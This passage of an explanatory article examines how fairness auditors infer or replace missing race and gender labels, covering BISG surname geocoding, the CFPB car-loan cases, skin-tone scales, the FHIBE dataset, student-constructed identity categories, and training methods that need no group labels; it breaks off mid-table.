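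Researchers also can't use a causal model with a two-valued sex column to estimate how a decision would change if the applicant were nonbinary, because the column has no such value. They can instead test how employers respond to a sign that an applicant is nonbinary. The economist Taryn Eames added pronouns to invented résumés and found that "they/them" reduced positive replies by about five percentage points. This result covers applicants who disclose their pronouns, but provides little evidence about nonbinary people whom employers take for men or women.

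Some people's records contain conflicting signals. A transgender woman might apply under her current name with a diploma in her former one. Switching her recorded sex would not test the effect of this mismatch, which is the likely source of trouble. A better experiment would compare her file with an otherwise identical one in which the names match.

Dong and Wang distinguish "traditional" sexism, which targets women and femininity, from "oppositional" sexism, which targets people who depart from gender norms. An experiment can easily confuse the two. Mossé and colleagues discuss a study in which a male and a female actor, both wearing skirts and makeup, attend job interviews with identical résumés and answers. If the employer prefers the woman, it may be because the man broke a gender norm, and the employer might still prefer a man in a suit to either of them.

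## Can group labels be inferred when nobody has been asked?

Researchers who send out invented résumés choose the names, so they know which group each name is meant to suggest. An auditor of a real lender often doesn't know the applicants' race or gender, because nobody recorded it.

Group labels are sometimes missing for legal reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations generally bar American lenders from asking applicants about race, religion, national origin or sex, partly to stop loan officers from using the answers to discriminate. Mortgages are the main exception, so an auditor can look up applicants' reported race in mortgage records but not in car loan records. In other cases, people decline to answer because they value their privacy or distrust whoever is asking. Osoba, He and colleagues report in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026)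 that LinkedIn has race or ethnicity data for only about 6% of its American members, who volunteered it in a survey.

Labels can also arrive too late. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025), Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues studied 5.3 million adults whose race American primary care practices eventually recorded. The practices recorded it after a delay for 73% of them. Anyone comparing racial groups' health right after the first quarter of 2018 would have had to omit 41% of that quarter's patients. Patients with delayed records were older and less healthy on average, so omitting them skews the comparison.

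### Guessing from a surname and an address

The usual solution in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Marc Elliott and colleagues published in 2009 for research on health care. It uses census data on how people with each surname describe their race, and on where the members of each race live. For a person with surname *s* in area *g*, the probability of belonging to group *r* is:

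P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

The denominator sums the same product over all groups, so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose half of the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and the applicant lives in an area that is home to 0.2% of all Black Americans and 0.05% of all white Americans.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the race, given the surname | 0.5 | 0.5 |
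| Probability of the address, given the race | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| Product | 0.001 | 0.00025 |
| Product divided by the total (0.00125) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The second row gives the share of each group that lives in the area, not the share of the area's residents who belong to each group. There are roughly 40 million Black and 190 million white Americans, so this area would have about 80,000 Black and 95,000 white residents. The address still shifts the estimate toward "Black", because Black Americans are four times as likely as white Americans to live there.

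The method assumes that among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. This is often false, because relatives who share a surname may live near each other. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a correction by Philip Greengard and Andrew Gelman, who used state voter files to count how often surnames and places occur together.

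BISG can output only the categories in its census tables. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used six: Hispanic, white, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiracial. The last five exclude Hispanics, so Afro-Latinos count only as Hispanic. An auditor using this version can't compare Chinese with Indian applicants or find discrimination against Middle Eastern applicants, whom it counts mostly as white.

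The CFPB excluded applicants whose names were not on the surname list, and this group probably included many recent immigrants. The list has 151,671 entries and covers about 90% of the population, according to the bureau's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014).

### Should auditors keep the probabilities?

An auditor can give each person the most likely label, or keep the probabilities and count someone as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. The probabilities are better for counting people. If 100 applicants all have the probabilities in the table, assigning the most likely label counts all 100 as Black, while adding up the probabilities gives 80 Black and 20 white applicants. These totals can still be slightly off. In the CFPB's own test, they were 4% too high for Hispanic applicants, according to Rata Associates' *BISG Proxy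 Methodology* (2026).

Measuring a gap between groups is harder. Suppose two lenders each receive 100 applications from Northside, where every applicant has an 80% chance of being Black, and 100 from Southside, where every applicant has a 20% chance. All applicants who are not Black are white, and the probabilities are accurate.

- Lender A discriminates by race. In both districts, it approves 50% of Black applicants and 70% of white ones.
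- Lender B ignores race but favors one district. It approves 54% of applicants from Northside and 66% from Southside.

Both lenders approve 54 people from Northside and 66 from Southside, so an auditor without race labels sees identical records.

| Gap between white and Black approval rates | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 20 points | 7 points |
| Estimate from the likeliest label | 12 points | 12 points |
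| Estimate weighted by probability | 7 points | 7 points |

Weighting gives the right answer for Lender B but misses most of the gap at Lender A. Using the most likely label gives the wrong answer for both. No calculation could do better with these records alone, because the same records could have come from either lender. In 2022, Nathan Kallus and colleagues proved more generally that inferred labels usually aren't enough to determine a disparity exactly, but that an auditor can calculate the range of disparities that fit the data.

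### The car-loan cases

The best-known use of BISG was in car lending. Dealers who arranged loans for Ally Bank could add a markup to the interest rate, and the CFPB concluded that minority borrowers paid higher markups. In December 2013, the bureau and the Justice Department ordered Ally to pay $80 million to harmed borrowers. Cases against Honda's and Toyota's finance companies and Fifth Third Bank followed in 2015 and 2016.

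Lenders and their advisers attacked the method. Edgeworth Economics' *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race* (2016) gives the example of a Ms. Smith in Washington, D.C., for whom BISG returned a 74.7% chance of being white and a 20.4% chance of being Black. The bureau added up such probabilities to estimate the number of minority borrowers. This makes sense for a large group, because among 1,000 borrowers with Ms. Smith's probabilities, about 204 should be Black. But a 20.4% probability is little help in deciding whether Ms. Smith herself should get compensation.

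Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Whitepaper Issued by CFPB in Defense of Its Use of Proxy Statistical Methods* (2014) objects that the bureau was using statistics alone to prove discrimination and had already extracted over $100 million from car lenders. In a study for a lenders' trade association that year, Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane tested BISG on mortgage records that included reported race and found that it tended to exaggerate racial gaps. In 2015, House Republican staff called the bureau's work "junk science".

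Dong and Wang see this as opponents using statistical correctness to attack anti-discrimination law. The critics had an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't make them wrong about the errors.

The bureau has since given up this kind of enforcement. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau told Congress in spring 2026 it was no longer using disparate impact, the doctrine under which a lender can be liable for a neutral-looking policy that disproportionately harms a protected group. Under a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow such claims. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not accept this reading. Some insurance regulators are moving the other way, and Colorado has drafted a testing framework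 that relies on inferred race.

### How wrong labels distort a regression

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested inferred labels on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race when registering. They added first names to the BISG calculation and gave each voter the most likely label. About 81% of the labels were right, but the method labeled nearly a third of Black voters (140,072 of 433,825) as white.

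They then matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code, and estimated how much more per month each group paid than white voters did.

| Extra monthly premium | Reported race | Mislabeling alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

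For the middle column, they gave each voter the average premium of the voter's reported group, then averaged these premiums by inferred label. Because about 22% of the voters labeled Black were white and 11% of those labeled white were Black, the two averages move closer together.

With actual premiums, the Black-white gap came out 29% too large instead. The program tends to label Black voters in mostly white areas as white, and white voters in mostly Black areas as Black. If premiums are higher in mostly Black areas, the labels partly measure neighborhood rather than race. Adjusting for age, sex, and local levels of income, poverty and unemployment did not remove the exaggeration.

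The premiums in this study varied only by ZIP code, age and sex, so the study resembles the case of Lender B, where using the most likely label exaggerates the gap. A lender that reacted to applicants' appearance would be more like Lender A. Daniel Greenwald and colleagues found in 2024 that inferred race understated gaps in loan approval compared with race judged from photographs. Xin and colleagues recommend using inferred labels for diagnosis, not as a definitive measure of discrimination. Their experiment doesn't directly test the CFPB's method, which kept the probabilities.

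Keeping the probabilities didn't solve the problem in health care, where Gosciak and colleagues used them to fill in race records that arrived late. The predictions scored 93.6 for Hispanic patients but only 67.5 for Native American patients, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Filling in the records improved estimates of how common each of six diagnoses, tests and procedures was within racial groups, but it significantly improved estimates of the gaps between groups for only three of the six.

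### A system that never assigns a category

LinkedIn uses BISG to check whether its ranking software treats racial groups equally. Its engineers decided never to assign a member to a race and never to store the estimates. Osoba and colleagues describe a process that divides the information between two teams:

1. The fairness team calculates probabilities for each member and combines them with the survey answers, after randomly changing about 5% of the answers to protect the people who gave them.
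2. The product team encrypts the results it wants to test, such as how well the software ranked jobs for each member.
3. The teams match their records using member IDs that both have encrypted, then delete the IDs.
4. The fairness team adds up the encrypted results, weighted by the race probabilities. The encryption allows this without revealing the individual results.
5. The product team decrypts only the totals.

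Neither team sees a member's identity, race probabilities and results together. The company tested two ranking systems and found no statistically significant differences between racial groups.

That result is only mildly reassuring. When a name and address are weak evidence of race, a member counts almost equally toward every group, which shrinks the estimated gaps between groups. The company reports a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap, but intervals can overlap even when a difference is statistically significant. The intervals also don't include the uncertainty in the race estimates. In one test, the engineers combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into a single group to get enough data, so they could have missed a problem that affected only one of these groups.

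The encryption protects members' privacy, but it can't make the guessed group labels more accurate. Osoba and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no category for Middle Eastern members.

### Can an illegitimate label give a valid measurement?

A further objection to inferring gender is that a wrong guess misgenders someone. Many fairness researchers believe both that nobody should predict other people's gender and that studies using predicted gender have found real discrimination. Dong and Wang try to reconcile these beliefs by separating two questions.

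Dong and Wang argue that every gender prediction is illegitimate to some degree because it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. A prediction assigns people a gender without asking them, reinforces norms about how men and women look or what their names are, and sorts everyone into a short list of labels.

Validity here is measurement validity, which a prediction can have without being legitimate. An oppressive state might identify the members of a persecuted group with perfect accuracy and still have no right to do so. Conversely, people's own answers can be the wrong data for a particular question, as in these examples from Dong and Wang:

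| | Valid for measuring | Invalid for measuring |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported gender (legitimate) | Wage differences | Discrimination by online recruiters |
| Perceived gender, inferred from online photographs (illegitimate) | Discrimination by online recruiters | Wage differences |

Street harassers, like recruiters, react to the gender they perceive, and may target a nonbinary person they take for a woman. Dong and Wang therefore think inferred gender can validly measure traditional sexism, which targets women and femininity, but not oppositional sexism, which targets people who depart from gender norms. A model with only two gender labels hides discrimination against nonbinary people, and its misgendering of them is itself oppositional sexism.

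#### Three uses

Image generators are the easiest case. Researchers want to know whether a request for a picture of a doctor mostly produces men. The people in the pictures don't exist, so nobody is misgendered, and perceived gender is the only gender they have. Classifying them still reinforces stereotypes about appearance. Researchers can reduce this harm by comparing the images with clusters of reference images instead of labeling each one directly.

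The case for inferring gender in films is much weaker. Some researchers have used software to label the gender of faces frame by frame and compare men's and women's screen time. The software can misgender the actors, who are real people, and audiences judge gender from voices and dialogue as well as faces. In one study, the label "androgynous" meant that several genders were on screen or that the model was unsure. Dong and Wang suggest identifying the actors and looking up their biographies or character descriptions, though using facial recognition to identify them raises its own ethical problems.

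Researchers infer gender from names to study who publishes and who gets cited, often using records of babies' sex at birth. This confuses sex with gender, and the gender associated with a name can vary between languages. "Juan" is a man's name in Spanish, but it is also the romanized spelling of a Chinese character common in women's names. For a study of hiring, Dong and Wang propose asking recruiters what gender they perceive from each name and training a model on their answers.

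Dong and Wang advise researchers to look first for alternatives to inference, such as linking records to people's own answers. In their view, even a perfectly accurate model is unacceptable if the disparity it measures is trivial. They say researchers should define gender narrowly and use inputs that fit the definition. Clothing and hairstyle are better than facial structure, because people have more control over them and observers notice them. They also advise researchers to draw conclusions only about groups, and to keep the model's continuous scores instead of turning them into labels.

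#### Replies to those who reject all prediction

Keyes, who rejects automatic gender recognition altogether, could ask how something illegitimate can ever be acceptable. Dong and Wang borrow an idea from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that restricting a right always needs a justification but violates the right only if there is none. On this view, an auditor may sometimes use a prediction even though it has no authority over anyone's gender. The position is coherent, but it makes the justification for an audit depend on its benefits, and an audit that leads to no change has no benefit to justify the harm. People also use tools for purposes other than the original one. Dong and Wang note that advertisers can use BISG, which Elliott's team designed for health research, to target individuals.

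Vagrant Gautam and colleagues, including Keyes, argued in 2024 that inferring real people's gender from their names is unacceptable, and that the results are often invalid. Names don't map neatly onto genders, researchers confuse different aspects of gender, they need self-reported data to check their models, and their choice of categories shapes their conclusions. Dong and Wang reply that continuous scores and narrower definitions can reduce the first three problems, and that the last affects all research on discrimination. Dong and Wang agree that inferring real people's gender from names is illegitimate, but the two groups disagree about whether that settles the matter.

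Their argument about validity needs one more condition, because choosing the right concept doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of the gap, as the example of Lender A shows. Estimates based on continuous scores can miss most of a gap when a decision-maker reacts to something the scores don't capture. Dong and Wang advise checking results against self-reported data where it exists, but self-reports are the wrong benchmark for perceived gender. An auditor would instead need a sample of gender judgments by people like the recruiters under study.

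The line between the two kinds of sexism is also less clear than their conclusion suggests. They concede that a model trained to recognize visible signs of gender nonconformity could measure some of the discrimination that gender-nonconforming people face. The stronger reason not to build such a model is that a hostile government or employer could use it to find them.

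## What could be used in place of the standard categories?

A model can infer missing labels in a dataset, but only using the categories in its training data. Researchers who object to those categories have proposed asking people better questions, measuring something closer to the cause of the harm, creating new groups, and training models to protect badly served people without labeling anyone.

### Better questions

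The least disruptive option is to keep asking about race and gender but let people choose several answers, write in their own, or answer separate questions about traits that a single question used to combine.

When people can mark several answers, the analyst has to decide where each person counts. Suppose a lender's form allows more than one race.

| Boxes ticked | Applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|
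| Black only | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Black and white | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| White only | 200 | 140 (70%) |

If the 20 people who ticked both boxes form their own group, the gap between Black and white applicants is 20 points. If they count in both groups, the approval rates are 55% for Black applicants (66 of 120) and 71% for white applicants (156 of 220), and the gap is 16 points. Either method is defensible, but an auditor should choose one before seeing the results, based on how the lender's staff probably perceive them.

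In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) count each person in every group that person marked. Their dataset, Sony AI's FHIBE, contains photographs for testing computer vision. According to the supplement, people had to give at least one region of ancestry, such as Africa, and could add subregions, such as Eastern Africa. Someone who marked only "Africa" is counted in all five African subregions. This keeps everyone in the analysis, but it makes the subregions look more alike than they are, because the same people appear in each.

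Many fairness tools can't use such detailed answers. Wang and colleagues looked at 26 widely cited papers that proposed fairness algorithms. Only 16 of the algorithms could handle an attribute with more than two values, and only seven of those papers reported results for more than one axis.

#### Turning write-in answers into groups

Write-in answers take more work to analyze. An analyst typically corrects the spelling, matches common answers to a list, has two people independently sort the rest, and checks how often they agree. The analyst then has to merge small groups or leave them out of the statistics. In FHIBE, for example, every write-in answer became "Not Listed", and the team withheld what participants wrote to protect their privacy.

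The rules for sorting people's answers into categories can affect the results more than the answers themselves. The US census counted 9 million multiracial people in 2010 and 33.8 million in 2020. Between the two counts, the Census Bureau added write-in spaces for white and Black respondents and began recording up to six write-in answers instead of two. Under its rules, someone who ticked "White" and wrote in a Latin American nationality could count as both white and "Some Other Race". The sociologists Paul Starr and Christina Pao argued in 2024 that the increase came largely from these changes.

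#### Separate questions about sex and gender

Many survey researchers recommend a two-step method, in which respondents give the sex on their original birth certificate and then their current gender. Someone who answers "female" and "man" counts as a transgender man, even if he would not tick a box marked "transgender".

Even a low error rate matters a great deal when a group is small. Suppose 1% of a million respondents are transgender, and 0.5% of the others are counted as transgender because they ticked the wrong box by accident. The survey will count about 10,000 transgender people and 4,950 others, so about a third of the group will be misclassified. The National Crime Victimization Survey reduced this problem by reading people's answers about sex assigned at birth and current gender back to them and asking if they were correct.

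A badly worded question can distort data more than accidental ticks do. The 2021 census of England and Wales asked, "Is the gender you identify with the same as your sex registered at birth?" About 262,000 people (0.5% of those aged 16 and over) answered no, and 6% skipped the voluntary question. But people who spoke English poorly were unusually likely to answer no, which suggests that some had misunderstood. In 2024 the statistics regulator removed the figures' accredited status. Scotland's 2022 census asked more directly whether people were trans or had a trans history, and 0.44% said yes. The similar totals don't show that the England and Wales figures are reliable, because errors in both directions can leave a total about right while putting the wrong people in the group.

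Refusals to answer are usually a smaller problem. In American surveys, people tend to skip questions about income more often than questions about gender identity. A bank that asks the same questions may get more refusals, because applicants have more reason to fear how it will use their answers.

### Measuring skin color instead of race

For some technologies, the relevant characteristic is physical. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, and skin pigment absorbs some of the light. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues found that oximeters missed low oxygen levels in Black patients nearly three times as often as in white patients. They used race because hospital records contain it, but a manufacturer that wants to fix the device needs data on patients' skin pigment.

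Fairness researchers have mostly used the Fitzpatrick scale to classify skin tone, including in the study that found face-analysis software made the most errors on darker-skinned women. Thomas Fitzpatrick, a dermatologist, devised the scale in 1975 to help choose safe doses of ultraviolet light for patients. It classified people by how easily they burn and tan. The original four types all described white skin, and Fitzpatrick later added two for brown and black skin.

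Arun Vemury, who directed a biometrics center at the US Department of Homeland Security, objects that computer vision researchers don't use the Fitzpatrick scale even when they say they do. A Fitzpatrick type comes from a survey about sensitivity to sunlight or from a doctor's examination, but the researchers have people judge skin color from photographs. Vemury adds that even a properly assigned type is an unreliable guide to pigment. In *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments*, Krishnapriya (2022) found that people who rated the same photographs on a six-point scale gave inconsistent answers.

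The sociologist Ellis Monk designed a ten-point scale specifically for skin tone, which Google released in 2022. Google Research's *Consensus and subjectivity of skin tone annotation for ML fairness* (2023) reports a test in which five people from each of five world regions rated each image. Ratings differed significantly between regions, but the consensus across all five was close to Monk's ratings. A company that hires all its raters in one country may therefore get consistent labels that people elsewhere would dispute. A paper of the same name introduces 1,515 images and 31 videos for training raters, and finds that trained raters can match an expert even in difficult lighting.

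Perceived race can affect skin-tone ratings too. The psychologists Daniel Levin and Mahzarin Banaji found that people judge a gray face to be lighter or darker depending on what race they think it is. In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) criticize researchers for using untested scales and unclear procedures. In their experiments, the order of the colors on the scale and whether raters could see a face affected how much they agreed.

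An instrument avoids these problems, at least when the person is present. A common measure is the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180 / π

L* is the skin's lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and b* is its yellowness. Skin with L* = 65 and b* = 15 has an angle of 45°, which counts as light. With L* = 40 and the same b*, the angle is −34°, which counts as dark. *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity* compares two instruments that measure skin color with the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales, partly to show that doctors can't infer pigment from US race categories. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that oximeter makers use the Monk scale to select test participants and also measure their skin with an instrument.

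A skin-tone scale is useful when light or appearance causes the harm, but not when an employer discriminates by surname.

### Photographs from people who agreed to be tested

FHIBE combines self-description with physical measures. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, with 44.7% of the images from Africa. The participants gave informed consent, were paid at least the local minimum wage, and can withdraw at any time and keep the money. They reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, and their skin type on the six-point scale. Xiang and colleagues collected pronouns rather than gender because people usually share their pronouns more openly. This reduces the risk of exposing someone, but it groups a nonbinary person who uses "she" with most women.

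The dataset also records details such as hairstyle, pose and lighting. These helped the team look for what lay behind gaps between groups.

| Gap between groups | Feature linked to it |
|---|---|
| One program for finding faces did worse for people who use "he" | Baldness |
| Programs for checking whether two photographs show the same person did worse for people who use "she" | More varied hairstyles |
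| Programs for labeling the parts of a face did worse for older people | Gray or white facial hair |

A developer who knows only that a program fails more often on women might collect more photographs of women. If the developer knows that the failures are linked to hairstyle, they can make the program less sensitive to it, which would also help men who change their hair. The link is a correlation, so the developer should check that the gap in failure rates between women and men closes.

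Results for skin color were less consistent. Programs that detect people in a scene were more accurate for darker skin in FHIBE but for lighter skin in another dataset, FACET. For one of these programs, Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference by skin tone when most of the body was visible, so much of the apparent difference may have come from how people stood or what hid them.

They also found much larger disparities when they grouped people by both skin tone and ancestry than by either alone. This is a reason not to treat color as a substitute for ancestry. Some of the increase is unsurprising, though, because smaller groups tend to produce larger gaps by chance. Combining age, pronouns, ancestry subregion and skin type gives 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each.

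The team tested two general-purpose models, CLIP and BLIP-2. CLIP chose a gender-neutral description for 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she", as if men were the default. When asked what crime a person had committed, BLIP-2 gave toxic answers more often about people of African or Asian ancestry. Both models are several years old, so these rates are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

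#### What it cost

Sony AI bought 28,703 images for about $308,500 and spent another $450,000 on checks, legal work and a data platform. That is roughly $74 per image in the final dataset, excluding the salaries of the 25 staff who worked on it at various times over two to three years. Problems with consent or copyright forms alone led the team to reject 5,855 images.

Paying people also gave them a reason to cheat. The team removed 3,848 images that might have shown someone other than the person who sent them in. It then searched by hand for photographs of 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found some online for 14 of them. At that rate, photographs of more than 50 of the people it didn't check would also be online, although a photograph found online can still be a genuine submission. The removals disproportionately affected older people, people with lighter skin and people of European,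 American or Oceanian ancestry, so the effort to protect consent also changed who is in the dataset.

FHIBE is a test set, and few developers could afford to build a training set of millions of images the same way. Its photographs are also less varied than those from the web, so some programs probably score better on it than they would in ordinary use.

### Asking "Who am I?" twenty times

Even a carefully worded question about race assumes that race is worth asking about. Belitz, Ocumpaugh and colleagues (2023), in *Constructing categories*, propose letting the people affected by a system suggest the categories. Their example is MATHia, software that adapts math lessons to each student, and their method has four steps:

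1. Students answer the question "Who am I?" up to 20 times, in their own words. The sociologists Manford Kuhn and Thomas McPartland introduced this exercise, the Twenty Statements Test, in 1954.
2. Researchers sort the answers into categories from earlier studies and add new ones where the answers don't fit.
3. Interviews help the researchers understand the answers and how students experience the software.
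4. Researchers use the resulting groups in ordinary fairness tests, for example to check whether the software predicts every group's knowledge equally well.

The categories form a hierarchy, so an analyst can study athletic activities separately or merge them into "Interests and Activities". A student can also belong to several groups. For example, someone who writes both "American" and "Cape Verdean" has two nationalities.

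*Constructing categories* pays special attention to whether students see themselves as a "math person". No law protects this identity or its opposite, but it can affect how much students learn. The identity also depends partly on other inequalities, since richer students and those with enthusiastic teachers tend to be more interested in math, and many people still consider it a male subject. If software works badly for students who think they are bad at math, comparing its performance by gender may show only a small gap.

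Being a "math person" has weaknesses as a category that race and sex don't share to the same degree. Good tutoring software should treat a struggling student differently, so a difference in lessons isn't by itself a sign of unfairness. The software can also change a student's category, because a student who keeps getting lessons that are too hard may stop being a "math person". Researchers would need to ask students whether they are "math people" before they start using the software.

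#### What students wrote

The 2023 paper was a proposal with pilot data. *Exploring Student Identity in Adaptive Learning Systems through Qualitative Data* (Belitz, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 118 students in a small city in the northeastern United States.

| Identity | Students who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Being a student | 79 (67%) |
| Gender | 65 (55%) |
| Intellectual interests or abilities | 62 (53%) |
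| Race or ethnicity | 45 (38%) |

The students' free answers were often more precise than the school's records. Students listed as white called themselves Portuguese, Italian or Irish, and five students had ethnic identities from outside the United States that didn't fit neatly into American racial categories. One student was nonbinary, which the records didn't show. But a researcher who relied only on the free answers would have no racial label for 62% of the students, even though teachers and classmates presumably still notice these students' race.

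The study then combined the answers about being a student and about intellectual matters into a "learning identity". Students who mentioned one completed more math lessons over the year (a rank correlation of 0.23), while mentioning race or gender made no significant difference. The researchers describe this as a positive impact of learning identity on outcomes, but the correlation doesn't show that, because doing well in math may lead students to mention a learning identity. The correlation is also small, and the study didn't test whether the software was fair.

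#### A fairness test with the new groups

Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity*, ran such a test on programs they built to detect boredom, confusion, concentration and frustration from what students do in MATHia. They used classroom observers' notes as the correct answers. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the confusion detector scored 72 for boys and 62 for girls. The boredom detector scored 56 for students who described themselves positively as learners and 74 for those who gave neutral descriptions such as "student".

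Nasiar and colleagues flagged any difference of at least ten points on two measures of accuracy. They flagged 13 of 48 comparisons by learner identity and 7 of 48 by gender and race together, and conclude that learner identity shows the most variation. They flagged nothing on a third measure, which compares the overall spread of predictions.

The evidence is thin because the groups are small. Only ten students described themselves negatively as learners, and the frustration detector scored a high 94 for them. But observers recorded frustration 42 times among 163 students, so these ten may account for only two or three of the cases. Nasiar and colleagues didn't test whether chance could explain such differences. They also report analyzing 95 students, but their group sizes add up to 183. They treat the differences as a reason for larger studies, not as proof of bias.

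The test also lost some of the flexibility that motivated the method. To compare groups, the researchers put each student in one group per category. A student with four neutral statements and one positive statement was labeled "neutral", and many students who called themselves both Black and West African counted only as West African. In every category, the largest group was students who hadn't mentioned that category.

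### Learning race-like groups from segregation

In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes start from a dilemma. A system that ignores race can reproduce racial inequality, but a system that uses racial labels helps keep the categories alive. They suggest looking for segregation directly and treating the groups it separates as the protected ones. For neighborhoods, the method works like this:

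1. Describe each person with yes-or-no features related to appearance, social class and ancestry, but not race.
2. Add up the features of everyone in each neighborhood, and scale the totals so that neighborhoods are comparable.
3. Use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of features that varies most between neighborhoods.
4. Calculate each person's score on that combination and divide people at a cut-off.
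5. Use the resulting groups as the protected attribute *A* in an ordinary fairness test.

Suppose a city's neighborhoods differ mainly in a combination of traits that gives darker skin a weight of 0.8 and low income a weight of 0.6. A poor person with darker skin scores 1.4, a richer person with darker skin 0.8, and a poor person with lighter skin 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.7, the first two belong to the same group. In a city where neighborhoods differ mainly by income, the weights and the groups would be different. Benthall and Haynes also outline a version for social networks, which uses pairs of connected people instead of neighborhoods.

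The groups would adapt to local conditions and could reveal a form of segregation that has no official name. But Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested the method. They suggest comparing its groups with people's recorded race, since a poor match might mean the method misses racial inequality.

Hanna and colleagues share their criticism of racial data but raise three objections to this solution:

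- **Race exists socially.** People use it to sort one another, and institutions act on it. Replacing it with something similar avoids the problem of measuring it.
- **Segregation is only one setting.** Race works differently in courts, schools and workplaces, so groups learned from neighborhoods may make little sense there.
- **People will read the new groups as race.** Geneticists warn that genetic ancestry isn't race, yet customers of DNA-testing companies interpret it that way.

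The objection about settings is the most serious. Groups based on neighborhoods might help reveal that a lender favors one district, but they would be a poor way to find a lender that rejects Black applicants wherever they live. The first objection is decisive only if the new groups replace racial labels, and an auditor could use both. The third applies to almost any measure that correlates with race, including skin tone.

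The method also depends on choices it was meant to avoid. It can't find segregation by caste or language if nobody records them. And an analyst who picks skin color and ancestry as features has already decided which traits define a race-like group.

### Protecting people without labeling them

Other researchers try to train models without using demographic groups. Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues explained in 2018 why ordinary training can make a small disadvantage grow. A model that minimizes its average error will mostly suit the majority. If a voice assistant often misunderstands people with a certain accent, some of them stop using it, so the next version learns from even fewer of them and serves them worse.

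Their remedy, distributionally robust optimization, minimizes an upper limit on the average error of any group above a chosen size, whoever its members are. The model's loss, ℓ, is a number for how wrong it is about one person. Instead of the average loss, training minimizes:

C × √(average of max(ℓ − η, 0)²) + η

The cut-off η (eta) is the value that minimizes the whole expression, and C is larger when the developer wants to protect smaller groups. People whose loss is below the cut-off have no influence on the model, and the others have influence in proportion to how far their loss is above it.

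For example, suppose the loss is 0.2 for eight people and 0.9 for two, and the cut-off is 0.1. Each of the eight is 0.1 above the cut-off and each of the two is 0.8 above it, so the two have two-thirds of the total influence (1.6 of 2.4), compared with a fifth in ordinary training. Hashimoto and colleagues found that this method served the minority better in simulations and in a text-completion experiment for speakers of African American and standard American English.

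The main weakness is that the people with the highest losses may simply have wrong records. If a clerk typed "defaulted" for someone who repaid, the method gives extra weight to fitting that mistake.

#### An adversary that has to find a pattern

Preethi Lahoti and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with adversarially reweighted learning. It trains two models against each other:

1. The learner makes predictions, trying to keep the weighted error low.
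2. The adversary sees each person's features and true outcome, and gives more weight to the kinds of people the learner gets wrong.
3. The learner trains again with the new weights, and the process repeats.

With *n* people in the data, and a score *f* from the adversary for each, person *i* has the weight:

1 + n × fᵢ / (sum of all scores)

Suppose 20 of 100 loan applicants have short credit histories but repaid, and the learner keeps rejecting them. If the adversary gives each of them a score of 1 and everyone else 0, each of them gets a weight of 6 and everyone else gets a weight of 1. Many of the 20 might be recent immigrants, and the method would help them without data on immigration status. The adversary is a simple model, so it can't single out scattered typing errors that have nothing in common. Like multicalibration, the method looks for groups that a simple rule can describe, but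 it uses no protected attributes.

Lahoti and colleagues kept race and sex out of training and used them only to check the results. Compared with ordinary training, the accuracy score for the worst-served group rose by about two points on the Adult data and one point on data about law students, but did not differ significantly on COMPAS. The gains are modest, and the method can't help a group whose members have nothing in common in the recorded features.

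#### Later results

Large neural networks create another difficulty because they can fit almost every training example. This leaves no badly served part of the training data to find, even if the model still fails on new people. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues showed in 2020 that this happens even when the developer knows everyone's group, and that limiting how closely the model fits the training data helps.

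In 2021, Evan Liu and colleagues proposed a simpler approach, which is to train a model and then train again with extra weight on the examples it got wrong. On average across four datasets, this closed about three-quarters of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and a method that used group labels for every training example. But they still needed group labels for a smaller set of examples to choose the settings.

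Complicated methods can also look better than they are when compared with poorly tuned ordinary training. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tests fairness methods for image models and finds that well-tuned ordinary training often rivals them. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images, could improve both accuracy and equality between subgroups. The benchmark covers fairness methods in general, so it doesn't settle how well label-free ones work, but it shows that they need to be compared with well-tuned ordinary training.

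Like equalized odds and multicalibration, all of these methods treat the recorded outcomes as true, so they can't correct managers' biased ratings.

### How the alternatives compare

| | Representation | Sample size | Comparison over time | Use as legal evidence |
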